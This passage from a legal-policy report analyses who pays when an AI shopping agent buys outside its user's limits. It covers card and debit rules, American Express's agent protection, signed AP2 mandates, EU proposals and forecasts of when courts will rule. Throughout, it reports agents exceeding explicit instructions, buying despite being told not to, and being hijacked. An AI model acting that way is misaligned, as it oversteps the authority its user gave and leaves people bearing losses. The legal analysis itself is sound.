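A 1978 case suggests that this test protects customers no better than the debit card rule, although it appears to. In *Martin v. American Express*, decided by an Alabama appeals court, Robert Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. Martin had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account go above $1,000. The court held that he had authorised the use of the card and owed the full amount, and that the issuer had no duty to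 enforce a customer's limit. A judge who treated an AI agent like Martin's associate would make the user pay for the ticket.

Goodwin similarly thinks the authority test arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The case is an imperfect match because an Alabama court's reading of a federal statute doesn't bind other states' courts, and a merchant may have better grounds for trusting a person holding a card than unknown software that places an order.

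Credit card customers can also use Regulation Z to dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The airline delivered what the agent ordered, so the user would have to argue that they never accepted the ticket. That argument depends on whether the agent's acceptance counts as the user's, which is again a question of attribution.

Few disputes will get that far. Goodwin explains that when the customer wins, the merchant bears the loss in practice, and a merchant with too many reversed payments risks penalties or losing its card processor. A small seller may therefore refund a doubtful claim rather than fight it. Goodwin also warns sellers about "buyer's remorse", meaning customers who dislike what the agent chose and describe their complaint as a delivery problem. The credit card user may well recover the $1,400, but the refund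 would be little evidence of who was legally right.

Businesses have less protection than consumers. State law, rather than Regulation E, governs commercial transfers and all wire transfers. If a bank and its business customer agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company whose agent wires money to the wrong supplier would usually have to pursue the supplier or the agent's provider to recover the money.

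### Why the provider may be the real target

In autumn 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents large American retail banks, brought together bankers, card networks, AI companies, regulators and consumer groups for two days. The resulting white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), concludes that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes because of the furnishing exception. It is less certain than Goodwin and leaves open whether giving an agent access to an account counts as furnishing a card, and what happens when someone compromises the agent.

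The association also worries that agents might choose payment systems with weaker protections. Card networks promise customers more protection than the law requires, funded by merchants' fees. An agent looking for the lowest price might instead pay through a new system based on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Such a system might not offer chargebacks or be covered by Regulation E, so a user who saved a few dollars on the flight could lose the easiest way to dispute the charge.

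The association expected no quick action from Congress or regulators and suggested that the industry write its own rules. Its members would benefit if neither new statutes nor customers' complaints put the loss on banks. The association conceded in its white paper that many customers will turn to their bank when an agent goes wrong, whoever is liable.

If the bank is usually not liable, the user is left to seek recovery from the provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide the provider's liability case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. The $1,400 ticket is a fairly easy case because it broke two explicit conditions. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user gave but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was obviously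 required, even if unstated. The provider could reply that nobody can list every condition in advance and that the user chose software precisely to avoid trying.

The New York enforcement attorney whose view PYMNTS reported would make providers pay when their software exceeds its instructions. A sensible argument for this is that the provider can improve the software and spread the cost of errors over all its customers, much as the banks did with cash machine fraud. But a provider that charges $20 a month can't insure every purchase without raising its price or restricting what the agent may buy. A rule that covered only breaches of explicit, recorded limits would be easier to defend than one that also covered bad connections.

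Individual users may find it hard to get such a rule from a court. Participants at the bankers' meeting doubted that many customers would sue over small losses, because lawsuits are expensive and providers' terms usually require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. A state attorney general has not agreed to those terms and could sue a provider for deceptive advertising, for example if it promised that its agent always stayed within budget.

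### American Express promises to pay

American Express chose to cover some of these losses itself. When it announced the plan on 14 April 2026, its head of innovation, Luke Gebb, said there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual purchases. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that, in weighing the cost, Gebb expects agents to make fewer mistakes over time and customers who trust the protection to use their cards more.

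American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions:

1. The customer has a credit card that American Express issued in the United States.
2. The agent is registered with the company and uses its software kit.
3. The agent has sent American Express the purchase instruction, which the customer has confirmed as their own.
4. The purchase departs from that instruction.
5. The customer has first tried to return it to the merchant, where that is possible.

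The flight should qualify if the agent was registered and passed on the instruction, because anyone can check whether a ticket was refundable and cost less than $400. American Express would then cover the whole fare and other reasonable charges caused by the error. A user who had asked for the "best" flight would probably get nothing, because the company excludes instructions it cannot verify. The user in Goodwin's one-hour connection example would probably get nothing either, because that user never mentioned the connection.

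This protection avoids the legal questions about tools, persons and authority. American Express held Robert Martin liable for $5,300 after a business associate overspent. It would now compensate a customer for the same kind of overspending, but only if registered software did it. American Express can offer this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues most of its own cards and also runs the network. But it reserved the right to change the terms at any time, and courts would interpret this voluntary promise only if the company refused a claim.

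### Signed records of what the user approved

Goodwin reports that by June 2026 Visa required companies offering purchases through agents to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records. A provider that follows these rules avoids Visa's fines, but its own customers can still sue it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules published in September 2025, goes further by creating a record that other companies can check. The record is called a mandate. The flight purchase could work as follows:

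1. The user tells the agent to find a refundable flight for under $400.
2. The agent turns the sentence into precise limits, such as a maximum price, a refund condition and an expiry date.
3. The user checks the limits, and the user's device signs them with a secret key.
4. The agent shows the signed mandate when it tries to buy.
5. The other companies check the signature and compare the purchase with the limits.

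The signature works on the same principle as the digital signatures that Utah wrote into law in 1995. If anyone later changes $400 to $1,400, the signature no longer matches. A user who wants to approve the final purchase personally can sign the actual basket instead.

In the dispute over the $1,400 ticket, the airline's best argument was that it didn't know about the user's limit. If it had received a mandate for $400 and still sold the ticket, it could hardly say that the agent appeared to have authority, and the user would have a stronger claim of mistake because the airline had reason to know of it. Airlines may therefore prefer not to receive mandate details unless their systems can check them. A mandate can also hurt the user. If the agent wrote "$4,000" in it instead of "$400" and the user approved it without looking, the user's signature is strong evidence for the airline.

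Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, explains what can go wrong without such a link. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show a valid order, the provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's show the charge. All may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used a general permission the user granted weeks earlier.

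According to Luitel, AP2 supplies some of the missing evidence, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records. Luitel also wants the provider to keep the user's original words, so that an investigator can check whether the agent translated them correctly. This record matters most when an agent is hijacked, because a check against the signed limits could stop a $1,400 gift card but not a fraudulent purchase within those limits.

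The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would make some of this compulsory. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop technical standards for proving that a user gave an agent permission. It would not expressly require a single chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer and the payment company.

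### The United Nations model law and California's AB 316

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like the American model statute of 1999, it has no force until a legislature adopts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to whoever the parties agreed on, or otherwise to the person who used the system to take that action. For the flight, that person would normally be the user.

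Under the model law, unlike the American statute, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The user could probably meet the first condition, since a person who sets a $400 limit does not expect a $1,400 charge. But the airline had no reason to suspect that the charge was unexpected, so the ticket purchase stands. If the airline had received a signed $400 mandate, the user would probably win. The rule resembles the limit that Judge Emery set in 1887 for people who had reason to suspect an error in a telegram.

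California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy in claims for harm. The statute creates no new right to compensation and leaves other defences alone. The agent's provider could still argue that the instruction was ambiguous, that the user ignored a warning or that nobody could have foreseen the loss.

The word "used" means AB 316 can also work against users. A shopper whose agent damages a merchant's business could not avoid liability by blaming the software. It is less clear whether an unpaid airline fare counts as a "harm" under the statute, because the airline's claim would rest on a contract. If a court decided that it does, the user could not argue that the agent acted independently and would have to rely on the $400 instruction instead.

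### Europe's product liability rules and consumer law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective.

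The directive will do little to help the user with the $1,400 ticket, because it compensates people for injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A family might have a claim if a hijacked agent deleted their photographs, but they would need to rely on another law to recover savings that the agent spent.

Ordinary EU consumer law already solves part of the problem. A consumer who buys online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so an agent that orders the wrong shoes may cost its user only the return postage. Flights are exempt from this right, but airlines, like other online traders, must have the consumer explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay when placing an order, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. Otherwise, the contract doesn't bind the consumer.

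The law professor Christoph Busch points out that nobody knows whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for its user. His *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) adds that existing EU rules barely address how the user, the provider and the merchant should share the loss from a wrong purchase. The missing acknowledgement may be the best argument for a European user who wants to cancel an unwanted ticket. But a judge might well resist it, because accepting it would let any user cancel an agent's purchase after prices fell.

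### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would deal with such agents directly. It would replace 27 sets of national rules on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation. Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software that can make contracts for them, whether the company is an independent provider or a retailer with its own shopping assistant.

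According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, the main requirement is that consumers choose how purchases are approved when they first use an agent. They must choose whether to confirm every contract, to confirm only some contracts according to criteria such as a maximum price, or to let the agent buy without asking. They could change the choice at any time. When the agent asks for confirmation, it must first show the key information. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that this information includes the price and the merchant's identity, and that the provider must send the consumer a lasting record of the choice.

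That record would settle what the user had allowed, which is often the hardest fact to prove in these disputes. Suppose a European user told the agent to ask before spending more than €400, and it bought a €1,400 ticket without asking. The provider would probably have broken Article 26. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of the new digital duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. Consumers can already seek compensation for such practices, so the user could claim the loss from the provider. But these duties fall on the provider, so a breach would probably not cancel the contract with an airline that had done nothing wrong.

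Another clause applies when the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant. The agent must then disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation, even if the user has opted out of all confirmations. Travel sellers often earn commissions, so this clause could let users catch many wrong flights before the agent buys them. It would also make commission-funded agents slower to use than subscription-funded ones. Dolejš reports Busch's view that the disclosure should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

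Article 26 of the proposal excludes financial services, so it would not cover an agent that buys shares or insurance. Article 27 would relax the duty to provide information when software acts on both sides, which would be convenient for airlines but leave less evidence of what the buyer's side knew. According to Dolejš, the law firm Bristows thinks the definition may also cover simple shopping tools that only follow fixed rules.

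The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have not yet taken positions and may change the text. If they adopt it, the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls that short for a law that would make companies redesign their websites across the EU. It also reports that the Commission could fine offenders up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases.

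## When courts are likely to settle the main questions

If the EU adopts the Digital Fairness Act, it will settle some of the legal questions about AI agent transactions before most European judges have ruled on them. Congress did much the same in the United States for cash machines and electronic signatures. Where lawmakers did not act early, the questions took between six and 76 years to settle.

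### How long earlier answers took

The table gives three dates for each technology: when the public or businesses began using it, when a court first ruled on the question, and when courts or lawmakers settled it. The starting dates for computers and trading algorithms are rough, because companies adopted both gradually.

| Question | Use began | First ruling | Settled | Years from use to ruling | Years from use to settled |
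|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph: can the company limit its liability? | 1845 | 1852 | 1921 | 7 | 76 |
| Business computers: can a firm blame its computer? | 1952 | 1969 | 1972 | 17 | 20 |
| Cash machines: who pays for a thief's withdrawals? | 1969 | 1980 | 1979, by statute | 11 | 10 |
| Electronic signatures: are they valid? | 1995 | 2001 | 2000, by statute | 6 | 5 |
| Click-wrap: does a click on "I agree" bind the buyer? | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 3 | 6 |
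| Trading algorithms: can a trader undo a mistaken deal? | 1985 | 2015 | 2023, outside the US | 30 | 38 |
| **Median** | | | | **9** | **15** |

Courts often settled a question soon after the first ruling on it. Only the telegraph question took more than ten years to settle after the first ruling.

But the table leaves out questions that nobody settled, which are the closest to the case of the $1,400 ticket. American judges still disagreed in 1918 about whether a garbled telegram bound its sender, 73 years after the public began sending telegrams. Americans have shopped online since about 1995, but neither Congress nor the appeals courts have settled whether a buyer is bound when software goes beyond its instructions. A forecaster who used only the 15-year median would expect an answer to that question too soon.

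### What six hand-picked cases can show

Six cases are very few. If they were a random sample of all the technologies that ever raised such questions, there would be a 97% chance that the true median wait for a first ruling lies between three and 30 years, the shortest and longest waits in the table. The median would fall outside that range only if all six cases landed on the same side of it, which is as likely as six coin tosses all coming up the same (1 in 32). The narrower range from six to 17 years would have only a 78% chance of containing the median.

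These six are also a selective sample. Lawyers remember them because they ended in litigation, and an invention that nobody sued over would not appear in the table, so the waits probably look too short.

The medians also depend on which questions and technologies are included. If the click-wrap row covered sign-up screens without an "I agree" button, which courts did not settle until 2014, the median time to a settled answer would rise from 15 years to about 20. The median wait for a first ruling ranges from seven to 11 years, depending on which one technology is left out. The trading row is the least reliable because its start date comes from the United States and its end dates come from South Korea and Singapore.

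The table is still better than a guess. None of the six produced a ruling in under three years, and Congress answered two of the three questions that were settled fastest. AI agents that shop on ordinary websites have been on sale to Americans for less than two years, so it is normal that no court has ruled yet on a purchase the user disowns.

The click-wrap row starts with a preliminary order that one company won against others. If such orders count, AI agents got the fastest first ruling of all in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, although no shopper was seeking a refund in that case.

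### Why companies reach an appeals court first

Amazon sued Perplexity in early November 2025, and the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal nine months later. According to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Amazon asked for an injunction when it sued, Perplexity appealed the day after the judge's written order, and the appeals court then expedited the case.

Courts usually move much more slowly. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median federal civil case ended 6.9 months after filing in the year to June 2026, but the few that went to trial took 33.7 months to get there. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals in Months for Civil and Criminal Appeals Terminated* (2025) gives a median of 11.5 months from the notice of appeal to the decision for civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions. The middle column below uses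 the Ninth Circuit's own figures and those for its trial court in Northern California. The trial court figures come from U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* (2026), which also covers the other circuits.

| Stage | All federal courts (median months) | Northern California and Ninth Circuit (median months) | *Amazon v. Perplexity* (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing to end of case in the trial court | 6.9 | 7.0 | Still open after 13 |
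| Filing to trial | 33.7 | 29.9 | No trial yet |
| Notice of appeal to decision | 11.5 | 13.8 | 5 |
| First filing to decision on appeal | 30.4 | 32.3 | 9 |

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal quickly because it held the hearing three months after Perplexity appealed, when it normally takes about a year. The judges published their opinion 54 days after the hearing, close to the court's median of about seven weeks.

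Whoever loses a ruling on an injunction can appeal immediately, but an ordinary shopper who wants $1,400 back would not get an injunction, because a refund would repair the harm. The shopper has to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

Companies also have allies who want a ruling. Lawyers for seven groups of outside organisations, including the trade bodies for American retailers and airlines, appeared in the Perplexity appeal. Amazon could afford to keep litigating after it lost, and within two weeks it asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

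The ruling came quickly, but Smith noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents and decided as little as possible. At the trial court's usual pace, a trial on the rest of the lawsuit would start around May 2028 if the companies have not settled by then.

### Why consumers' disputes take longer

Suppose the user with the $1,400 ticket thinks they have an 80% chance of beating the airline in court, and the airline thinks the user's chance is 30%. The user values the claim at $1,120 and the airline values it at $420, so they are $700 apart. If a lawsuit would cost each of them $500, they should settle, because together they would save $1,000, which is more than the gap.

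The general rule is that a dispute goes to judgment only if

(user's estimate − airline's estimate) × amount at stake > both sides' legal costs.

With the same disagreement and combined costs of $40,000, which would be cheap for a federal case, the amount at stake has to exceed $80,000. Very few household purchases are that large, but the $3.7 million trade in *Quoine* was.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein used this reasoning in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) to argue that the cases judges decide are unrepresentative. When both sides can predict the result, they settle, so the disputes that remain are mostly the doubtful ones. This slows the arrival of precedents, because the easy cases that could have produced quick and uncontroversial ones tend to settle first.

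A bank or airline can also deliberately delay a ruling. It expects thousands of similar complaints, so a bad precedent would cost it far more than one refund, and it makes sense to settle the strongest cases and fight the weakest. But disputes over agents may involve four parties (the user, the merchant, the provider and the bank), and settlement talks can collapse when each waits for another to pay, which makes a ruling more likely.

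Lawyers often say that more than 90% of civil cases settle. Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, checked about 3,300 federal cases from the Philadelphia and Atlanta areas and found that the rate depends on what counts as a settlement. The law blog Indisputably summarized their main result in a headline, *Settlement Rates for cases closer to 67% than 90%*. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, proposed counting as settlements all cases that the parties resolved themselves, and trained machine learning models to find them in federal court data. They also start from the view that most civil cases settle.

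Trials are rarer than either figure suggests. Of the 355,243 federal civil cases closed in the year to September 2025, 1,462 (0.4%) ended during or after a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025). Without a single Florida district that closed 148,428 cases that year, the share is 0.7%. But judges often rule on the written evidence alone when the facts are not in dispute, and such a ruling can make law just as a trial can.

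Arbitration removes many of the remaining consumer cases. The law professor Imre Szalai found in 2019 that 81 of the hundred largest American companies had used arbitration agreements with consumers. Amazon had no such agreement with Perplexity, so arbitration did not block its suit. But arbitration clauses also produce early appeals, as they did with click-wrap terms. The first appellate ruling on an agent's click may therefore be about whether a court or an arbitrator hears the dispute, and the court may never reach the dispute over the purchase itself.

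Kyle Graham also observed in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (2012), a study of how injury law absorbed earlier inventions, that claims by early adopters may be harder to identify and to win. He warned that the first lawsuits over an invention may not be typical of later ones, although the rules they produce can last surprisingly long. *Amazon v. Perplexity* already looks like an example, because a lawsuit between two technology companies has produced the wording that lawyers will quote in disputes about shoppers.

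Then there is the number of purchases. Reliable counts are hard to find, though American Express's head of innovation implied in April 2026 that the market was still tiny. An invented example shows why volume matters:

1. Agents make 10 million purchases a year, and 1% are wrong, which gives 100,000 bad purchases.
2. Merchants and banks refund 99% of them, leaving 1,000 unhappy users.
3. One in a hundred of those users sues, which makes ten lawsuits.
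4. Two thirds of the lawsuits settle, so three or four are left.

Arbitration clauses would keep some of those disputes out of court. On these figures, a year could easily pass without a published ruling, but with ten times as many purchases it would be surprising if none appeared.

### From a median wait to a probability

A median wait can be turned into a probability if the chance of a ruling is the same every month. Call the median wait L years. After L years, half of all such questions still have no ruling, after 2L years a quarter have none, and after t years the share still waiting is 2^(−t/L). The chance of a ruling within t years is therefore

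1 − 2^(−t/L).

If the median wait for a ruling is three years, the chance of a ruling within two years is 1 − 2^(−2/3), or about 37%. This estimate depends heavily on L, the median wait.

| Median wait (L) | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 37% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 years | 11% | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| 9 years | 7% | 14% | 21% | 37% |
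| 15 years | 5% | 9% | 13% | 24% |

The formula's weak point is its assumption that rulings arrive at a constant rate. A new product has few users at first, and their lawsuits take time to reach a judge, so rulings should be rarer in the early years than the formula implies. With a nine-year median, the formula predicts that about two of the six technologies would have had a ruling within five years. Only one did, although six cases are too few to prove much.

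A rising annual chance of a ruling can make a large difference to the chance over several years. Suppose the chance is 10% in the first year. If it stays at 10%, the chance over three years is 27%. If the annual chance doubles along with the number of purchases, to 20% and then 40%, the three-year chance is 57%. If refund schemes like the one at American Express instead halve the annual chance each year, the three-year chance is 17%.

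The formula also ignores the time that has already passed. The chance of no ruling in the two years since agents went on sale would be 63% if the median wait were three years, and 86% if it were nine. The lack of a ruling so far is therefore slight evidence for a longer wait.

### Four dated forecasts

These estimates are as of 5 December 2026. Three of them start from the formula and are then adjusted by judgement.

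| Event in the United States | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A court publishes a merits ruling on an agent's purchase that the user disowned | End of 2027 | 12% |
| An appeals court rules on whether an agent's purchase, or its click on terms, binds the user | End of 2029 | 25% |
| A binding federal rule or statute expressly covers payments by AI agents | End of 2028 | 10% |
| The question between user and merchant is settled | End of 2032 | 15% |

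**A merits ruling by the end of 2027.** The ruling must be a public written decision on whether the user owes the money or who bears the loss. Preliminary orders and orders that only send the dispute to arbitration do not count. With median waits of three, six and nine years, the formula gives chances of 21%, 11% and 7% for a ruling within one year, an average of 13%.

The growing number of purchases raises the estimate. The short time left lowers it, because no complaint of this kind seems to be public yet. At the usual federal pace, a case would have needed to start in March 2025 to reach trial by the end of 2027, and agents had been on sale for only two months then. A ruling by then would have to come by a quicker route, such as a small claims court that publishes its decisions or a card issuer's suit against a customer who refuses to pay. This is possible, since Dorothy Judd won her cash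 machine case about eight months after her last loss, and Jake Moffatt had his decision 15 months after he bought his tickets.

**An appellate ruling by the end of 2029.** The formula is little use here because the table does not record first appeals, so it is better to work backwards from court statistics. The median civil appeal ends 30.4 months after the original lawsuit began, so a typical case would have to start by June 2027 to meet that date. Timing also varies by circuit. In the year to June 2026, the median appeal of any kind took 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and neighbouring states, and 15.9 months in the Second, which covers New York, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* (2026).

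A dispute over price alone would probably not reach that stage in time. Most of the 25% estimate comes from the chance of early appeals over arbitration clauses. A customer who sues over a subscription and says "my agent clicked that, I never saw it" would raise the question in an ordinary privacy or billing case.

**A federal rule or statute by the end of 2028.** A rule or statute would count even if it dealt only with record-keeping, as Senator Warner's bill mostly does, as long as it expressly covered agents' payments. Official guidance would not count. Congress acted about five years after online shops opened and ten years after the first American cash machine. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, estimates delays of more than five years for high-speed trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. A median of about eight years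 seems fair because two of those figures are only minimums. With that median, the formula gives a 16% chance within two years.

That is probably too high, because the large retail banks expect no quick action from Congress or the regulators and have not asked for any. A scandal could bring much faster action. According to the same notes, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, published new rules for halting trading about five weeks after the "flash crash" of May 2010. A comparable disaster involving shopping agents would have to happen before the end of 2028, and regulators would have to respond with a rule rather than a warning.

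The question between user and merchant is whether a merchant that knew nothing of the user's limit can hold the user to a purchase that broke it. For the question to count as settled, the usual number of appellate courts must decide it, or a statute covering most of the country must. The formula with a 15-year median gives a 24% chance of that within six years, by the end of 2032, but the median leaves out questions that were never settled.

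Estimating each step separately gives a lower figure. There is perhaps a 30% chance that an appeals court will have answered this exact question by the end of 2030. If one has, there is perhaps a 40% chance that a second will agree by the end of 2032 and no other court will disagree. Multiplying the two gives 12%, and the possibility of a uniform state law or an act of Congress might add three points, for a total of about 15%.

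The US Supreme Court is unlikely to speed this up, because contract law is mostly state law and the Court hears few cases. It decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). If one state court disagreed with another, as Tennessee's did with Maine's two years after Maine's ruling in the telegraph cases, that would be enough to keep the question open.

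## How courts are likely to decide each kind of dispute

Judges with no precedent look for an older situation that resembles the new one, and their choice often decides who pays. At the June hearing in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to the report on Stockopedia. The outcome for the user who wanted a refundable flight for under $400 and got a $1,400 ticket could depend on whether the judge compares the AI agent to a fax machine, a human assistant, a faulty product or a cash machine.

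### Four views of who should pay

People who hold the tool view compare an AI agent to a pen or a fax machine. They argue that whatever it does is its user's act, and that it has no authority to exceed, because only people and companies can hold authority. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement of Agency, a summary of American law that judges often follow: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

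The tool view also suits commerce, because if users could undo a sale whenever their agent broke an instruction, they could keep the tickets that turned out well and disown the rest, and the airline would have to take their word for what they had typed. Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions, and they would judge the programs' conduct by objective standards, as contract law already judges people. They conclude that nobody can escape a contract by pleading ignorance of what their AI agent was doing.

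Comparing an AI agent to a fax machine overlooks that the agent can choose which flight to book. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites a 2006 comparison of such software to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine" and considers descriptions of this kind out of date.

Supporters of the agency view answer that the law already has rules for helpers who make choices. A human assistant's purchase of the $1,400 ticket would bind the user only if the assistant had actual or apparent authority to buy it. These supporters argue that a user who sends software deserves at least as much protection.

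Agency law also has rules for vague instructions. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website, what goods or how much risk. Under the Restatement, a human agent must work out what the person giving the instructions would reasonably want, and sometimes has to go back and ask. By that standard, an agent that booked a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs may have exceeded its authority even if it met every stated condition. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that attributing an AI's acts in this way has the practical effect of legal personhood without making software a person.

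However, software cannot agree to act for anyone, and a user cannot sue it for exceeding its authority. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and does not propose applying it directly to AI agents. In a discussion of harm rather than contracts, he also quotes a warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Wu proposes treating the provider, rather than the software, as the party that holds authority and can exceed it. The user's dispute would then be with the provider, but providers usually deny in their terms that they are anyone's agent.

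The argument for holding the provider liable rests on who could have prevented the error. Kolt suggests allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to compensate for it. Suppose one provider's agents make 100,000 bad purchases a year and users lose $50 on each, or $5 million in total. A $1 million improvement that halved the errors would save users $2.5 million. No single user can make that improvement, and neither can the airline or the bank, which have no access to the software. The provider can, but has little financial reason to if users bear the loss.

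Ayres and Balkin would hold companies responsible for careless design and for offering the public a program with foreseeable risks, even if the companies warned about those risks. Their examples are defamation and copyright, but the reasoning also applies to shopping. Foreseeable risk is getting easier to prove. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions mean that companies deploying agents should now expect such harm.

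A provider can be careful and still sell an agent that errs once in a thousand purchases. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Liability without fault would cover those errors but raise the price of the service. Kolt adds that holding specialised agents to a higher standard could drive large companies such as OpenAI and Google out of that market and leave it to firms with fewer resources. American courts are also reluctant to let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for purely financial losses.

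The view that banks should bear the loss comes from the history of cash machines. Judge Thorpe made Citibank pay in 1981 partly because it had set up the system and could make it safer. Ross Anderson argued that banks that bear the cost of fraud have a reason to prevent it. A bank also sees millions of payments, can spread a loss over all its customers, and is the company the customer will call anyway.

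Banks built the cash machines, but they did not build the agents, and many are trying to keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase has moved to block outside agents from customers' accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*), and banks are rewriting their terms to ban them (Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*). Holding a bank liable for software it had tried to exclude would be harsher than holding it liable for its own machine. On the other hand, banks have detected agents inside accounts (CBS News, 2026, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*), and a bank that can spot an agent may be able to stop it. The view that banks should bear the loss seems better suited to a legislature than to a judge, because Congress has already written the rules on unauthorised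 payments and judges have to apply them.

### The analogy a judge is likely to choose

A comparison can change what people decide even when the facts stay the same. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2016) describes an experiment in which 485 people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. When the text called crime a virus, 56% of their recommendations were for more enforcement, compared with 74% when it called crime a wild beast. American aviation regulators also chose a comparison when they classed delivery drones as aircraft, which severely limited the drones' use. Calo notes that the regulators would have had no power over drones if they had compared them to carrier pigeons.

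Calo also searched a legal database for case summaries containing the word "robot", to see what judges mean when they apply it to people. Judges warned that a judge must not act like a robot, and they distrusted witnesses who sounded like one. The word repeatedly meant a machine that cannot depart from its instructions. If a judge pictures an AI agent that way, the person who gave the instructions is the obvious one to hold responsible. Calo thinks this picture is out of date. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016), a companion study of half a century of rulings on actual robots, finds that mistaken ideas about the machines led judges to questionable or contradictory results.

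Judges have followed this pattern with software. Murrah assumed in the State Farm case that a computer does only what people tell it, and in August 2026 Judge Smith called Perplexity's Assistant "a tool". Judge Lin is the main exception, since she refused to treat Workday's hiring software like a spreadsheet, but the agent in her ruling was the company. There is perhaps a 70% chance that the first American judge to rule on a disowned purchase will treat the AI agent as the user's tool, and a 30% chance that the judge will compare it to a human representative. The chance of any outcome is then

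0.7 × (chance if the agent is a tool) + 0.3 × (chance if it is like a representative).

### Six forecasts

The forecasts below concern the first published American decision on each question, whenever it comes. They assume that a court decides the question rather than the parties settling.

| Dispute | More likely outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| User against merchant over a purchase outside the instructions | The purchase binds the user, if the merchant did not know of the limit | 75% |
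| Customer against bank over the same purchase, on a debit card | The bank does not have to refund it | 80% |
| User against provider whose terms limit its liability | The limit holds | 60% |
| Merchant's software sells at about a hundredth of the normal price | The merchant can cancel | 85% |
| Customer against bank over a hijacked agent's payment, on a debit card | The bank has to refund it | 60% |
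| Arbitration clause that only the agent saw, on a clearly designed page | The clause binds the user | 65% |

### User against merchant

The closest case is *Ayer*, in which Judge Emery held a Maine lumber dealer to a price that Western Union had transmitted incorrectly. His main reason was that the dealer, not the buyer, had chosen to use the telegraph. That reasoning applies at least as well to a user who uses software to make purchases.

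The telegraph analogy fails in three ways. Western Union garbled a message the dealer had written, whereas an AI agent writes the order itself, so the airline receives exactly what the agent sent. Emery could be generous to the buyer because he made Western Union reimburse the dealer, but an AI provider's terms may leave the user with the loss. Judges today also have a statute on electronic agents, although it leaves attribution to older law.

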